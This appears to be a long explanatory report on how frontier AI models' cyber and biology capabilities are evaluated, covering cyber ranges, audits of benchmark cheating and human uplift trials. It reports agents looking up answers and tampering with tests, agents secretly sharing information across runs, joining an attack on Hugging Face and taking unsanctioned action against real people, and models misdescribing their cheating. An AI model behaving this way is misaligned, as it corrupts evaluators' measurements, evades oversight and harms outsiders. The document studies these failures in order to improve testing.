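These models differed much less on single tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual network attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. On tasks about finding and exploiting flaws, the scores were 100% and 85%. Small differences on single steps can become large ones over a long attack, as in the arithmetic above, so a range can separate models that look similar on single tasks. The single tasks may also have been too easy to show how much better Astra was.

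AISI was struck by how the Astra models got in. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Those ranges had planted routes, which may partly explain the difference, since an agent that can succeed with known techniques has little need for original research. This makes the new behaviour weaker evidence of a sudden jump in ability. But it does show that the models can do such research when a task requires it, which a range with a planted route might never have revealed.

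A week later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with one that Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed Zero Energy. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each made 12 attempts. Zero successes in 12 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%, and an attacker who can make many attempts may need only one success.

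### The head start inside the network

AISI intended the models to start outside the protected part of the network and work their way in. But a misconfigured router let them reach internal systems that should have been accessible only after they took over other machines. They still had no login credentials. Thesis9 reports that AISI describes this as effectively "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold.

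This kind of help is easy to miss because it involves no hint. But it removes a step, as naming the function that contains a flaw does, so the score doesn't measure how often the models could have got in by themselves. If GPT-6.2 Astra can always take control once inside, it will succeed in attacks from outside as often as it gets in. The 12 successes are compatible with it getting in 10% of the time or 90% of the time. The times and costs also leave out the work of getting in.

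The models' starting point doesn't quite match a normal foothold either. An intruder who has taken over an employee's computer can often use that employee's login and permissions, and the models had neither. They had more access than an outsider but probably less than many real intruders. The result suggests that the two Astra models would be dangerous to a network like this once someone had given them access, but it is poor evidence about whether they could break in on their own.

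The error affects the comparison between models much less. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with the head start, so the extra access was not enough to make the range easy. The two Astra models showed a capability that Sol did not, at least with the prompts and budget AISI used.

Deliberately starting an agent inside the network can be reasonable. Attackers sometimes get their first access from a stolen password or a deceived employee, and a company wants to know what would happen next. AISI says that The Last Ones and Cooling Tower both begin after an attacker has gained initial access. The agents in those ranges were therefore given both a planted route and a starting point inside the network.

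AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version of Zero Energy, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold inside it. Testers could then estimate how often a model gets in by dividing its success rate from outside by its success rate from inside. If a model succeeded in 12 of 12 runs from inside and 4 of 12 from outside, the estimate would be one in three. This estimate would be rough, because with 4 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate from outside could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%. It also assumes that a model that breaks in reaches a position as good as the foothold AISI would have given it, with enough budget left to continue.

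The December tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 included a seemingly similar comparison. Faisal describes two ranges, each with a planted route of 23 steps. In Doing Life, the models started inside the network and succeeded in 5 of 20 runs between them. In Doing Life Advanced, they started outside with no credentials and succeeded in only one of 20. However, the second range also had patched machines and accounts with fewer privileges, so the lower score can't be attributed to the starting point alone. Even the outside start included a planted way in, a website that the designers had deliberately made vulnerable.

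### Which way the other conditions push the result

Zero Energy differed from an attack on a real company in several other ways, some of which made it easier for the models and some harder.

| Condition | Effect on the models' success | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Higher than with the public version | The models did not refuse or limit their help |
| No security team was watching | Higher | Nobody could notice the attack and respond |
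| One Windows security feature was off, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards | Higher than on a fully protected network | The models faced fewer obstacles |
| The goal was narrow | Higher than for a complete attack | The models did not have to keep their access, avoid detection or do damage |
| The models had no internet access | Probably lower | They could not look up information or download tools |
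| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear | There were fewer ways in, but also less to search |

Testers who want to measure what a model can do should switch off its safeguards, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. The scores then apply to anyone who steals the model or gets round the safeguards, but not to ordinary users of the public version. They apply partly to approved customers. For example, OpenAI offers approved security professionals a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer refusals, although OpenAI still monitors how they use it. The difference between these groups barely matters for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the released model refused none of AISI's tasks, according to Faisal.

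The lack of defenders probably matters most. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no person or AI system that responded to incidents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, during which a security team could have noticed it. Irregular's tests add to the doubt about whether success on Zero Energy would carry over to a defended network. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, the ability to avoid detection that defenders would test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, even though their results on Zero Energy were completely different. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the policy research organisation RAND, argues that evaluations should include active defenders because passive targets leave out part of a real attack.

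On a defended range, a model's score would also depend on how good the defenders were. The same model might succeed against a tired night shift and fail against a well-staffed team. Testers would therefore have to describe the defenders as carefully as they describe the scaffold, or use the same automated defenders for every model.

The lack of internet access also stops an agent from attacking real systems by mistake, which is a good reason to accept a score that is a little too low. Some attacks need the internet or real people to deceive, so the range can't measure how well a model would carry them out.

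Irregular had earlier found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that this did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI then found that the model solved a hardened network in every completed run. The two results may not conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Irregular used different targets. The head start could also explain some of the difference, as could AISI's generous budget (the median run with GPT-6 Astra took almost two days). Without a test that holds these things constant, neither result is a reason to dismiss the other.

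### Why AISI calls the result a floor

Thesis9 quotes AISI as saying that readers should treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A model that scores 12 out of 12 on a range may be able to do more than the range can measure. Zorz notes that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might know the target's weak points or recognise sooner when the agent was wasting time.

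The floor applies only to the conditions of the test. GPT-6.2 Astra can take over this network, from this starting point and with nobody defending it, at least as well as AISI found. It might do worse against a network with a security team, or if it started outside the network, and a better scaffold might not make up the difference. Several of the conditions in the table made the test easier, so the floor is not a minimum success rate against real companies.

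Zero Energy also has little left to measure for models this strong. AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. Time and cost can still separate the two, although their success rates don't. GPT-6.2 Astra took a bit over a third as long as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 40% as much.

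## Help that the testers did not intend

The misconfigured router in Zero Energy gave the models access that AISI had not intended. Testers can also give away information by accident. They may call a run unguided because they supplied only a goal, even though the agent got the answer from its training data, a web page, a file left in the test environment or another run of the same test.

### How answers get into a test

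Most benchmarks reuse problems that somebody has already solved. Competitors often publish their solutions to puzzles like those in Cybench, and developers publish their fixes for flaws like those in CyberGym. If a solution was online when a company collected its training data, the model may have memorized it. Solving the problem is then poor evidence that the model could solve a new one. Memorization is hard to detect, because an agent that remembers where a flaw is goes straight to it, as a very skilled agent might.

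An agent with internet access can also search for a solution during the test. SWE-bench Verified, for example, asks agents to fix problems that developers have since fixed. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, points out that newer versions of the software therefore contain the answers. An agent that reads a full solution gets more help than Cybench's guiding questions would give it, yet its result counts as unguided.

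How much this inflates a score depends on whether the model needed the answer. Suppose it can solve a share *s* of the tasks by itself and finds an answer for a share *c* of them, regardless of whether it needs one. Its pass rate is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*

If *s* is 30% and *c* is 25%, the model passes 47.5% of the tasks. An auditor who discards every pass in which the model found an answer gets *s*(1 − *c*), or 22.5%. The model's real ability lies between the two figures, because it could have solved some of the discarded tasks without help.

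### Dreadnode's audit

In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues measured how often agents take such shortcuts. Their company, Dreadnode, sells a platform for testing AI systems on security tasks. They ran 22 models from seven developers on the 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, with internet access and a 30-minute limit per task.

Each model attempted each task once under three conditions. The baseline prompt contained no rule against cheating. The standard instruction told the agent to solve the task legitimately and not to look for the solution. The severe instruction listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. This produced 1,518 traces, or records of what an agent did. An AI judge read every trace, a program searched for signs of cheating that the judge missed, and people settled the remaining disagreements. Kouremetis and colleagues then dropped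 23 traces because one model had mostly stopped without attempting the tasks.

| Instruction | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Pass rate | Pass rate without cheated passes | Share of passes that involved cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

"Cheating" is a harsh word for what the agents did in the baseline runs, since nobody had told them not to search for solutions. That matters for judging the models' conduct, but the score overstates what they can do alone whether or not they broke a rule.

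Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating, and report that it inflated some scores up to fivefold. Their results suggest a smaller effect on measured ability. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks in the baseline condition, 11 of them with cheating. With the standard instruction, it passed 20 and cheated on none. The baseline score was therefore about right, even though most of the passes were bad evidence of ability. GPT-5.4, the model with the fivefold inflation, passed ten tasks in the baseline condition, only two of them without cheating. With the standard instruction, it passed nine without cheating.

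Across all the models, the clean pass rate was about 35% when the prompt forbade cheating, compared with a baseline pass rate of 41.5%. This suggests that cheating inflated the average score by six or seven points, not 15. The estimate is rough. The audit counted a search for a particular puzzle's solution as cheating even if the agent found nothing useful, so some discarded passes were probably genuine. But the audit could not detect remembered solutions, and the models may have seen some in training because they are all newer than the competitions the tasks come from, which were held between 2022 and 2024.

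Instructions greatly reduced the cheating but did not end it. Eight of the 22 models still had at least one cheated pass under the severe instruction. Models searched for published solutions on 25 tasks, down from 161, but tried to find answers in the test environment on 20 tasks, up from 15. That small rise could be chance, but the instruction clearly worked better against the searches. The effect also varied by model. Opus 4.8 went from attempting to cheat on 65.2% of tasks to none, while one Qwen model stayed at 17.4% in all three conditions.

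Kouremetis (2026), in a summary on Dreadnode's website, says the severe instruction made four models cheat more. The full paper treats such increases as noise, which is the better reading because, with one run per task, a model's result can change by about four tasks out of 23 by chance.

These results also cast some doubt on company scores. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench but, according to Kouremetis and colleagues, did not say it had checked the traces for cheating. In their audit, Opus 4.6 passed 20 of the 23 tasks in the baseline condition, 15 of them without cheating. Anthropic's claim could still be true, since the audit allowed only 30 minutes and one attempt. But none of the four developers in the study that report cybersecurity test results say they audited them.

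The problem extends beyond security puzzles. Kouremetis and colleagues cite DeepSWE, a 2026 study that traced 18–25% of Claude Opus models' passes on SWE-bench Pro to answers left in the software's history. Errors that large exceed many of the differences between scaffolds on the same kind of task.

### Why other audits found less cheating

CAISI searched its old test logs for cheating and found it in about 0.3% of those from Cybench. The Meerkat study, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, found it in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. Dreadnode's figure of 37.1% is more than a hundred times CAISI's and about eleven times Meerkat's.

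Part of the gap comes from how the rates were calculated. CAISI's rate is the share of all runs in which an agent solved the task with an answer it found online. Dreadnode's closest equivalent, cheated passes as a share of all runs, is 15.4% (78 of 506), or 2.2% (11 of 506) with the severe instruction. Using the closer definition and the severe instruction removes most of the gap, though Dreadnode's rate is still about seven times CAISI's.

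Meerkat's 3.4% and Dreadnode's 37.1% are both shares of successful runs. With the severe instruction, Dreadnode's rate falls to 5.9%, which is not far from Meerkat's. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may already have included rules against cheating. If so, the instructed runs are the fairer comparison. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted searches aimed at a particular puzzle, whereas Meerkat counted only confirmed use of a published solution or tampering with the test.

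CAISI also found differences between models, with three cases from GPT-5, one from o3, and none from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models may be more inclined to look for answers, or better at finding them. Greater capability alone does not explain this well, though, because Dreadnode found no systematic relationship between how many tasks a model solved and how often it tried to cheat.

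Task difficulty may also explain part of the difference. CAISI used all 40 Cybench tasks, while Dreadnode used only the medium-difficulty ones. An agent has little reason to look up the answer to an easy puzzle, so leaving out the easy ones would raise the rate of lookups. Neither audit tested this explanation.

Comparing AISI's results with Dreadnode's helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the set-up. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules, and counts attempts whether or not they succeed. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI ran five models 475 times each, and all five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. In Dreadnode's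 audit, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 56.5% of tasks with no instruction, 30.4% with the standard instruction and 8.7% with the severe instruction. AISI's tasks had explicit rules, and its rate falls between Dreadnode's two rates with instructions. The same model can therefore cheat at very different rates under different rules, although Dreadnode's sample of 23 runs per condition is small.

No audit catches everything. AISI calls its own rates lower bounds and found that asking the models was unreliable, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. CAISI warns that spot checks can miss rare cheating. If 3.4% of successful runs involve cheating, for instance, a reviewer who reads 20 of them has a 50% chance of seeing none:

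0.966^20 ≈ 0.50

CAISI recommends using AI tools to search every transcript. AISI uses such a tool to study cheating, and its staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. To AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores.

### When runs share information

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which agents turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a METR report, found that about 1,200 of them had shared information in more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these later took part in an attack on Hugging Face's systems. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the benchmark scored them, rather than stealing its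 answers.

The agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that a mistake in the benchmark had made impossible. AISI's most striking case of cheating also came from a test that an error had made impossible. Checking that tasks can be solved may therefore prevent some of this behaviour.

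The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their detailed counts are therefore less certain than the basic finding that the agents in the transcripts communicated. Greenblatt (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had also been communicating in similar ways during training since May.

Shared information can badly distort a success rate. Suppose an agent working alone solves a task in 2% of runs, and a tester starts 100 runs one after another. If the runs are isolated, about two will succeed. Now suppose that the first agent to succeed leaves its solution where every later agent can find and use it. The chance that at least one run succeeds is still 87%, but the expected number of successes is

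100 − (0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98^100) ≈ 57

On average, the tester would report a success rate of about 57% for an agent that succeeds 2% of the time by itself. Using 57% in the pass@k formula would predict an 82% chance of at least one success in two fresh runs, when the true chance is 4%.

Sharing also makes a result look more certain than it is. If every pair of runs has a correlation of *r*, then *n* runs give about as much information about the average success rate as

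*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent runs. With 12 runs and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. A perfect score in 12 runs is therefore much weaker evidence if one agent's discovery helped the rest.

Even after a failed run, an agent can save the next one a long search by passing on which approaches did not work. Shi and colleagues deliberately gave Opus 4.5 a summary of its failed attempt and could therefore report the effect. If agents share such information without the tester's knowledge, later runs receive guidance that nobody records.

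Cooperation between agents can be a legitimate part of a test. An attacker could run a thousand agents and let them share everything, and evaluators may want to know what such a group can do. They should then treat the group as one system, report its total computing budget, and repeat the test with separate groups, because each group provides only one result, however many agents it contains.

To measure what a single agent can do, testers need to give each run a fresh environment, with no shared storage or services where agents could leave information for one another. Testers can also compare early and late runs in a batch. If later runs succeed much more often on the same tasks, the agents may be sharing information.

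### Whether to allow internet access

Attackers normally have internet access, so a test without it may understate what a model can do. AISI allowed access in some of its tests for this reason. OpenAI, whose models were among those tested, says the aim was to let agents find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's.

That realism also created risks for people outside the test. In July 2026, AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. CyberScoop reports that agents sometimes left public notes for one another, so internet access also let them pass information between runs. AISI stressed that the models had not escaped from a closed environment, because it had deliberately given them internet access.

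AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes three changes: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how AISI designs tests and their environments. AISI then resumed most of its testing. Its later runs on Zero Energy had no internet access.

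Other evaluators also have to choose whether to connect test environments to the internet. The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) describes security firms that argue realistic conditions are necessary to measure what a model can do. The opposing argument is that testers have long isolated these environments to prevent harm to outsiders.

How much more realistic internet access makes a test depends on the test's purpose. If agents are looking for unknown flaws, there is no published answer to find, so access mostly gives them tools and documentation. If the test involves exploiting known flaws, a real attacker would look up a published method, so banning access could make the score too low. Evaluators use competition puzzles to estimate how a model would do on problems without a published solution, so looking up the answer defeats the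 purpose of the test.

Testers can keep some of the realism without an open internet connection by putting common tools and a fixed copy of technical documentation inside the environment. This would not cover everything an attacker could find, and testers would have to check the copy for solutions. But they would know what help was available, and every model would have the same material. New puzzles with no published solutions would address leaked answers, but not the danger that an open connection poses to real systems.

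Instructions alone do not solve either problem. In Dreadnode's audit, agents still tried to cheat in 8.5% of runs under the severe instruction. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that voluntary guidance issued by US agencies in October also urged developers to strengthen the controls around their tests.

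A score from a closed environment may still be too low, and testers can estimate by how much. They could run the same model on the same new tasks three times, first with no connection, then with the stored tools and documentation, and then with tightly controlled internet access. If the stored material gives most of the improvement that internet access does, an open connection adds too little to the measurement to justify its risks.

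## Trials that measure people working with a model

In the tests described so far, the testers chose what help to give the model or gave some by accident. Outside a test, much of the help comes from the person using the model, who picks the target, spots mistakes and decides when to try a different approach. An uplift trial measures how much people achieve with the model's help by giving comparable groups the same task, one with the model and one without it. The difference between their results is the uplift.

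Ideally, a random draw decides who gets the model, so that the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance. The word "uplift" has no agreed meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while AISI uses it for help with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, which doesn't involve people.

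### What the person adds

In an uplift trial, unlike an unguided run, the person can supply direction and judgement while the model supplies knowledge or labour. Suppose people succeed at a task 20% of the time without a model and 50% of the time with one, an uplift of 30 percentage points. If the model never succeeds alone, it is useful only to someone who can direct it, and an unguided run would miss the danger. If it succeeds in 60% of unguided runs, people are lowering its success rate, and an attacker would do better to let it work alone. The uplift is the same in both cases, so evaluators need uplift trials and unguided runs to tell them apart.

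### Security: teams that chose their own group

*Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing from the security training vendor Hack The Box, compares 120 AI-assisted teams with 958 human-only teams. The teams competed on 36 challenges over three days in November 2025, and people supervised the AI agents. The AI-assisted teams solved 27% of the challenges, and the human-only teams solved 16%.

The sources disagree about which teams these figures describe. Hack The Box's press release gives the 16% as the solve rate of "top human-only teams", and *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes both figures as results for top teams. The briefing applies them to teams that completed at least one challenge. The briefing is probably right, because 16% of the challenges is only about six, and the best human-only team solved all 36. The best AI-assisted team solved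 32.

Neither reading measures uplift, because the teams themselves chose whether to use AI, even though Hack The Box calls this the largest controlled comparison of its kind. A team that enters with a working AI agent has already shown some skill and commitment. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, and many may have tried one challenge and left. Some of the gap would therefore probably exist even if the AI had been no help. The gap could also understate the AI's benefit, if the strongest competitors preferred to work without it.

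### Security: a randomised trial

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack on a network to find its weaknesses. They matched the participants in 20 pairs, mainly by experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the Claude Code scaffold, and the other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of the network. Yu and colleagues also ran the same model and scaffold once without a person.

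| Result | People without the model | People with the model | Model alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for weaknesses found | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Total actions against forbidden targets | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The assisted person scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, so the uplift is very unlikely to be due to luck. But the averages don't show how much individual scores varied. The highest score, 158, came from someone without the model, while the best assisted participant scored 135.

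The model alone outscored the average assisted participant, but it did not get into the internal network. Yu and colleagues conclude that going deeper remained difficult without people. The evidence for this is weak because the model was run only once. Even a model that got in as often as the assisted participants did, 65% of the time, would fail 35% of the time.

The records of how participants used the model are better evidence that the participants contributed. All 20 assisted participants began by handing over the whole task, but together they intervened 1,131 times. In almost half of these interventions, they told the model what to do next. The largest share came when participants were trying to extend an attack beyond the first machines, where the model alone got stuck. Stronger models may need less of this steering. GPT-6.2 Astra needed none to take over AISI's Zero Energy range, although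 it had the advantage of starting inside the network.

The trial also recorded actions against targets outside the permitted area, which a count of successes would miss. Having a person work with the model did not reliably keep it within its limits. Fifteen of the assisted participants took at least one forbidden action, compared with two of the others. Four people accounted for 87% of the assisted group's forbidden actions, but the problem was still much more common in that group when Yu and colleagues excluded those four.

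### Biology: novices in a laboratory

The largest randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work found much less uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

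The trial mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks. In the assisted group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The assisted group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

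The trial's result was this uncertain because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. If the models had raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the improvement only 36% of the time.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. The assisted group did better on four of the five individual tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the assisted group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059). Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

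Novices gained far more from models on computer-based biology tasks than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to models beat novices with only the internet on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four with expert scores. But the models alone often beat the novices using them. Laboratory work also needs manual skill, and mistakes can take days to show. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

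### Biology: trials by AI companies

Anthropic tested people with more training when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a difficult laboratory procedure. Six had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 had Mythos Preview. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

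Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, significantly fewer than the internet group's plans, and plans written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody produced a complete plan. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors in five runs without a person, so there is no sign that the biologists improved on what the model could do alone.

The groups were too small to support fine distinctions. In an earlier trial, ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, one fewer than the group using its successor. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, but chance could also explain a gap of that size. Someone with a good written plan would also still have to do all the laboratory work.

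Amazon ran a much larger trial of planning, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for misuse in one of four fields. Some worked without the model, some had it from the start, and some used it only to revise a plan they had written without it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology but some in one of the other fields. After Amazon added safeguards and repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the limits.

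Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of the assisted biology plans, even though the model did not materially improve the plans overall. Good advice produces uplift only if people can use it and could not have found something as useful elsewhere. Nobody carried out the plans, so the results depend on the experts' judgement of what would have worked.

### Whether novices or experts gain more

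Hack The Box's results seem mixed on whether AI helps weaker or stronger teams more. AI-assisted teams had a solve rate 3.2 times as high as human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%, which suggests that weaker teams gained more. In speed, however, stronger teams seem to have gained more. In the top 5%, AI-assisted teams finished challenges about four times as fast as human-only teams, while Mitchell reports that weaker AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams because they often got stuck in unproductive loops.

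The speed figures are uncertain. Hack The Box reports that AI-assisted teams were 43% faster across all the teams that solved challenges, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower. The solve rates are hard to compare for a different reason, because strong teams have less room to improve. Which group gains more can depend on whether gains are measured as ratios or in percentage points. If a model raises novices from 5% to 15% and experts from 50% to 80%, the novices' rate triples while the experts' grows by a factor of 1.6, but the experts gain 30 points and the novices only ten.

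The clearest evidence that novices gain more than experts comes from reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code). *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with 24 novices and 24 experts. With a language model, the novices understood programs about twice as fast, which brought them to the experts' level, while the experts barely improved. The novices benefited mainly from the model's summaries of what each part of a program did, which experts can often work out for themselves.

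Anthropic has similar but weaker evidence from biology. In June 2026, it paired six biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5 to design a way to protect a crop from disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all the specialist pairs, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With only six pairs, this result would occur one time in five if the two groups were equally good.

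When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialists were slightly ahead, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Neither exercise had a group without the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The non-specialists were microbiologists with PhDs, so the result may not apply to novices.

Other findings suggest that models help experts more. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 gave more help with chemistry to people with more scientific expertise, although non-experts also benefited. In September, it observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Hong and colleagues suspect that the novices in their trial also had trouble catching errors. The models often gave wrong information for one of the laboratory tasks, and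 the assisted group requested materials for that task sooner than the unassisted group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

These findings are consistent if novices gain most when they mainly lack knowledge that the model can supply reliably, and experts gain most when the model makes mistakes that are hard to notice. For example, a novice benefits immediately from reading a correct summary of a program, but may lose a week following a wrong laboratory instruction before finding out. This explanation is plausible, but no trial has tested it by giving novices and experts the same model on both kinds of task.

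The answer affects how evaluators should interpret the scores of models tested alone. If novices with a model do as well as experts, the model does not need an expert's guidance, and unguided runs should give a fair idea of what novices could achieve. If experts gain more, the model still depends on someone to choose a direction and catch its mistakes, so unguided runs will understate what an expert could do with it, and runs with good hints will overstate what a novice could do.

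### Slow trials, poor use and rare successes

A trial with people takes much longer than a benchmark. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to one of its authors (METR, 2026). Four new leading models came out while it was running. When the results appeared in February 2026, the models tested were at least six months old, and AI companies have since released much stronger ones. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how much a novice could do with a current model.

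Participants may also use a model badly. In the novice trial, they had four hours of training in how to use language models, and 40% of the assisted group never gave a model a picture of their work. An attacker with months to prepare could learn to use a model better or build a scaffold for the task. But the participants who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

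The comparison group can cause problems too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that people in this group may use AI after hours or come across AI-generated text in ordinary searches. Either would make the uplift look too small. Low motivation among participants would have the same effect if real attackers would try harder and make better use of the model. Testers also have to decide what the comparison group may use. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, so a new model can show a large uplift even if it adds nothing to what last year's models could do.

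Small trials can also miss rare successes, which matter a great deal if one success could be catastrophic. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 people in the assisted group if testers want to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. Even then, the chance of seeing at least one is only

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Testers would need about 300 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. With 12 people, the size of Anthropic's group, the chance is 11%. Even one success would not show that the model caused it, because someone in the comparison group might have succeeded too.

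### Why testers still need people

Trials have these weaknesses partly because they include how people use a model, which other tests leave out. A benchmark can show that a model knows the answer, but not whether someone will ask the right question, believe a wrong reply or be able to act on a correct one. Before the novice trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues then surveyed 77 experts and experienced forecasters, who predicted that 27% of the assisted novices would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the others. The actual rates were about 5% with a model and 7% without one, so people who knew the benchmark results had greatly overestimated how much the models would help novices.

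Companies often ask a few experts to probe a model instead. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes an exercise in which two experts used simple prompts to test whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would come up with new biological threats, and found it weak at this. Probing is fast enough to keep up with new releases and can reveal abilities that a trial would miss, but only a trial with a comparison group can show how much the model added. Such trials were rare until recently. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of the seven AI companies it reviewed, and that trial had groups of eight to ten people.

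The METR article proposes a compromise in which companies keep using benchmarks for each new model, and researchers run large trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. Trials of expert teams would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

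The proposal depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers. It cannot do this for copies of an openly published model that people have already downloaded, so a trial of such a model can prevent harm only if it comes before release.

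## Discoveries in mathematics and cryptography with and without human direction

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems in mathematics and found weaknesses in cryptography. The companies that ran the systems described the human help very differently, from "no human input" to guidance by experts. The results are strong evidence that models can do original work. They are much weaker evidence of how models would do with less direction or how often they succeed, since a report of a discovery usually describes one success, while a trial with people also counts failures.

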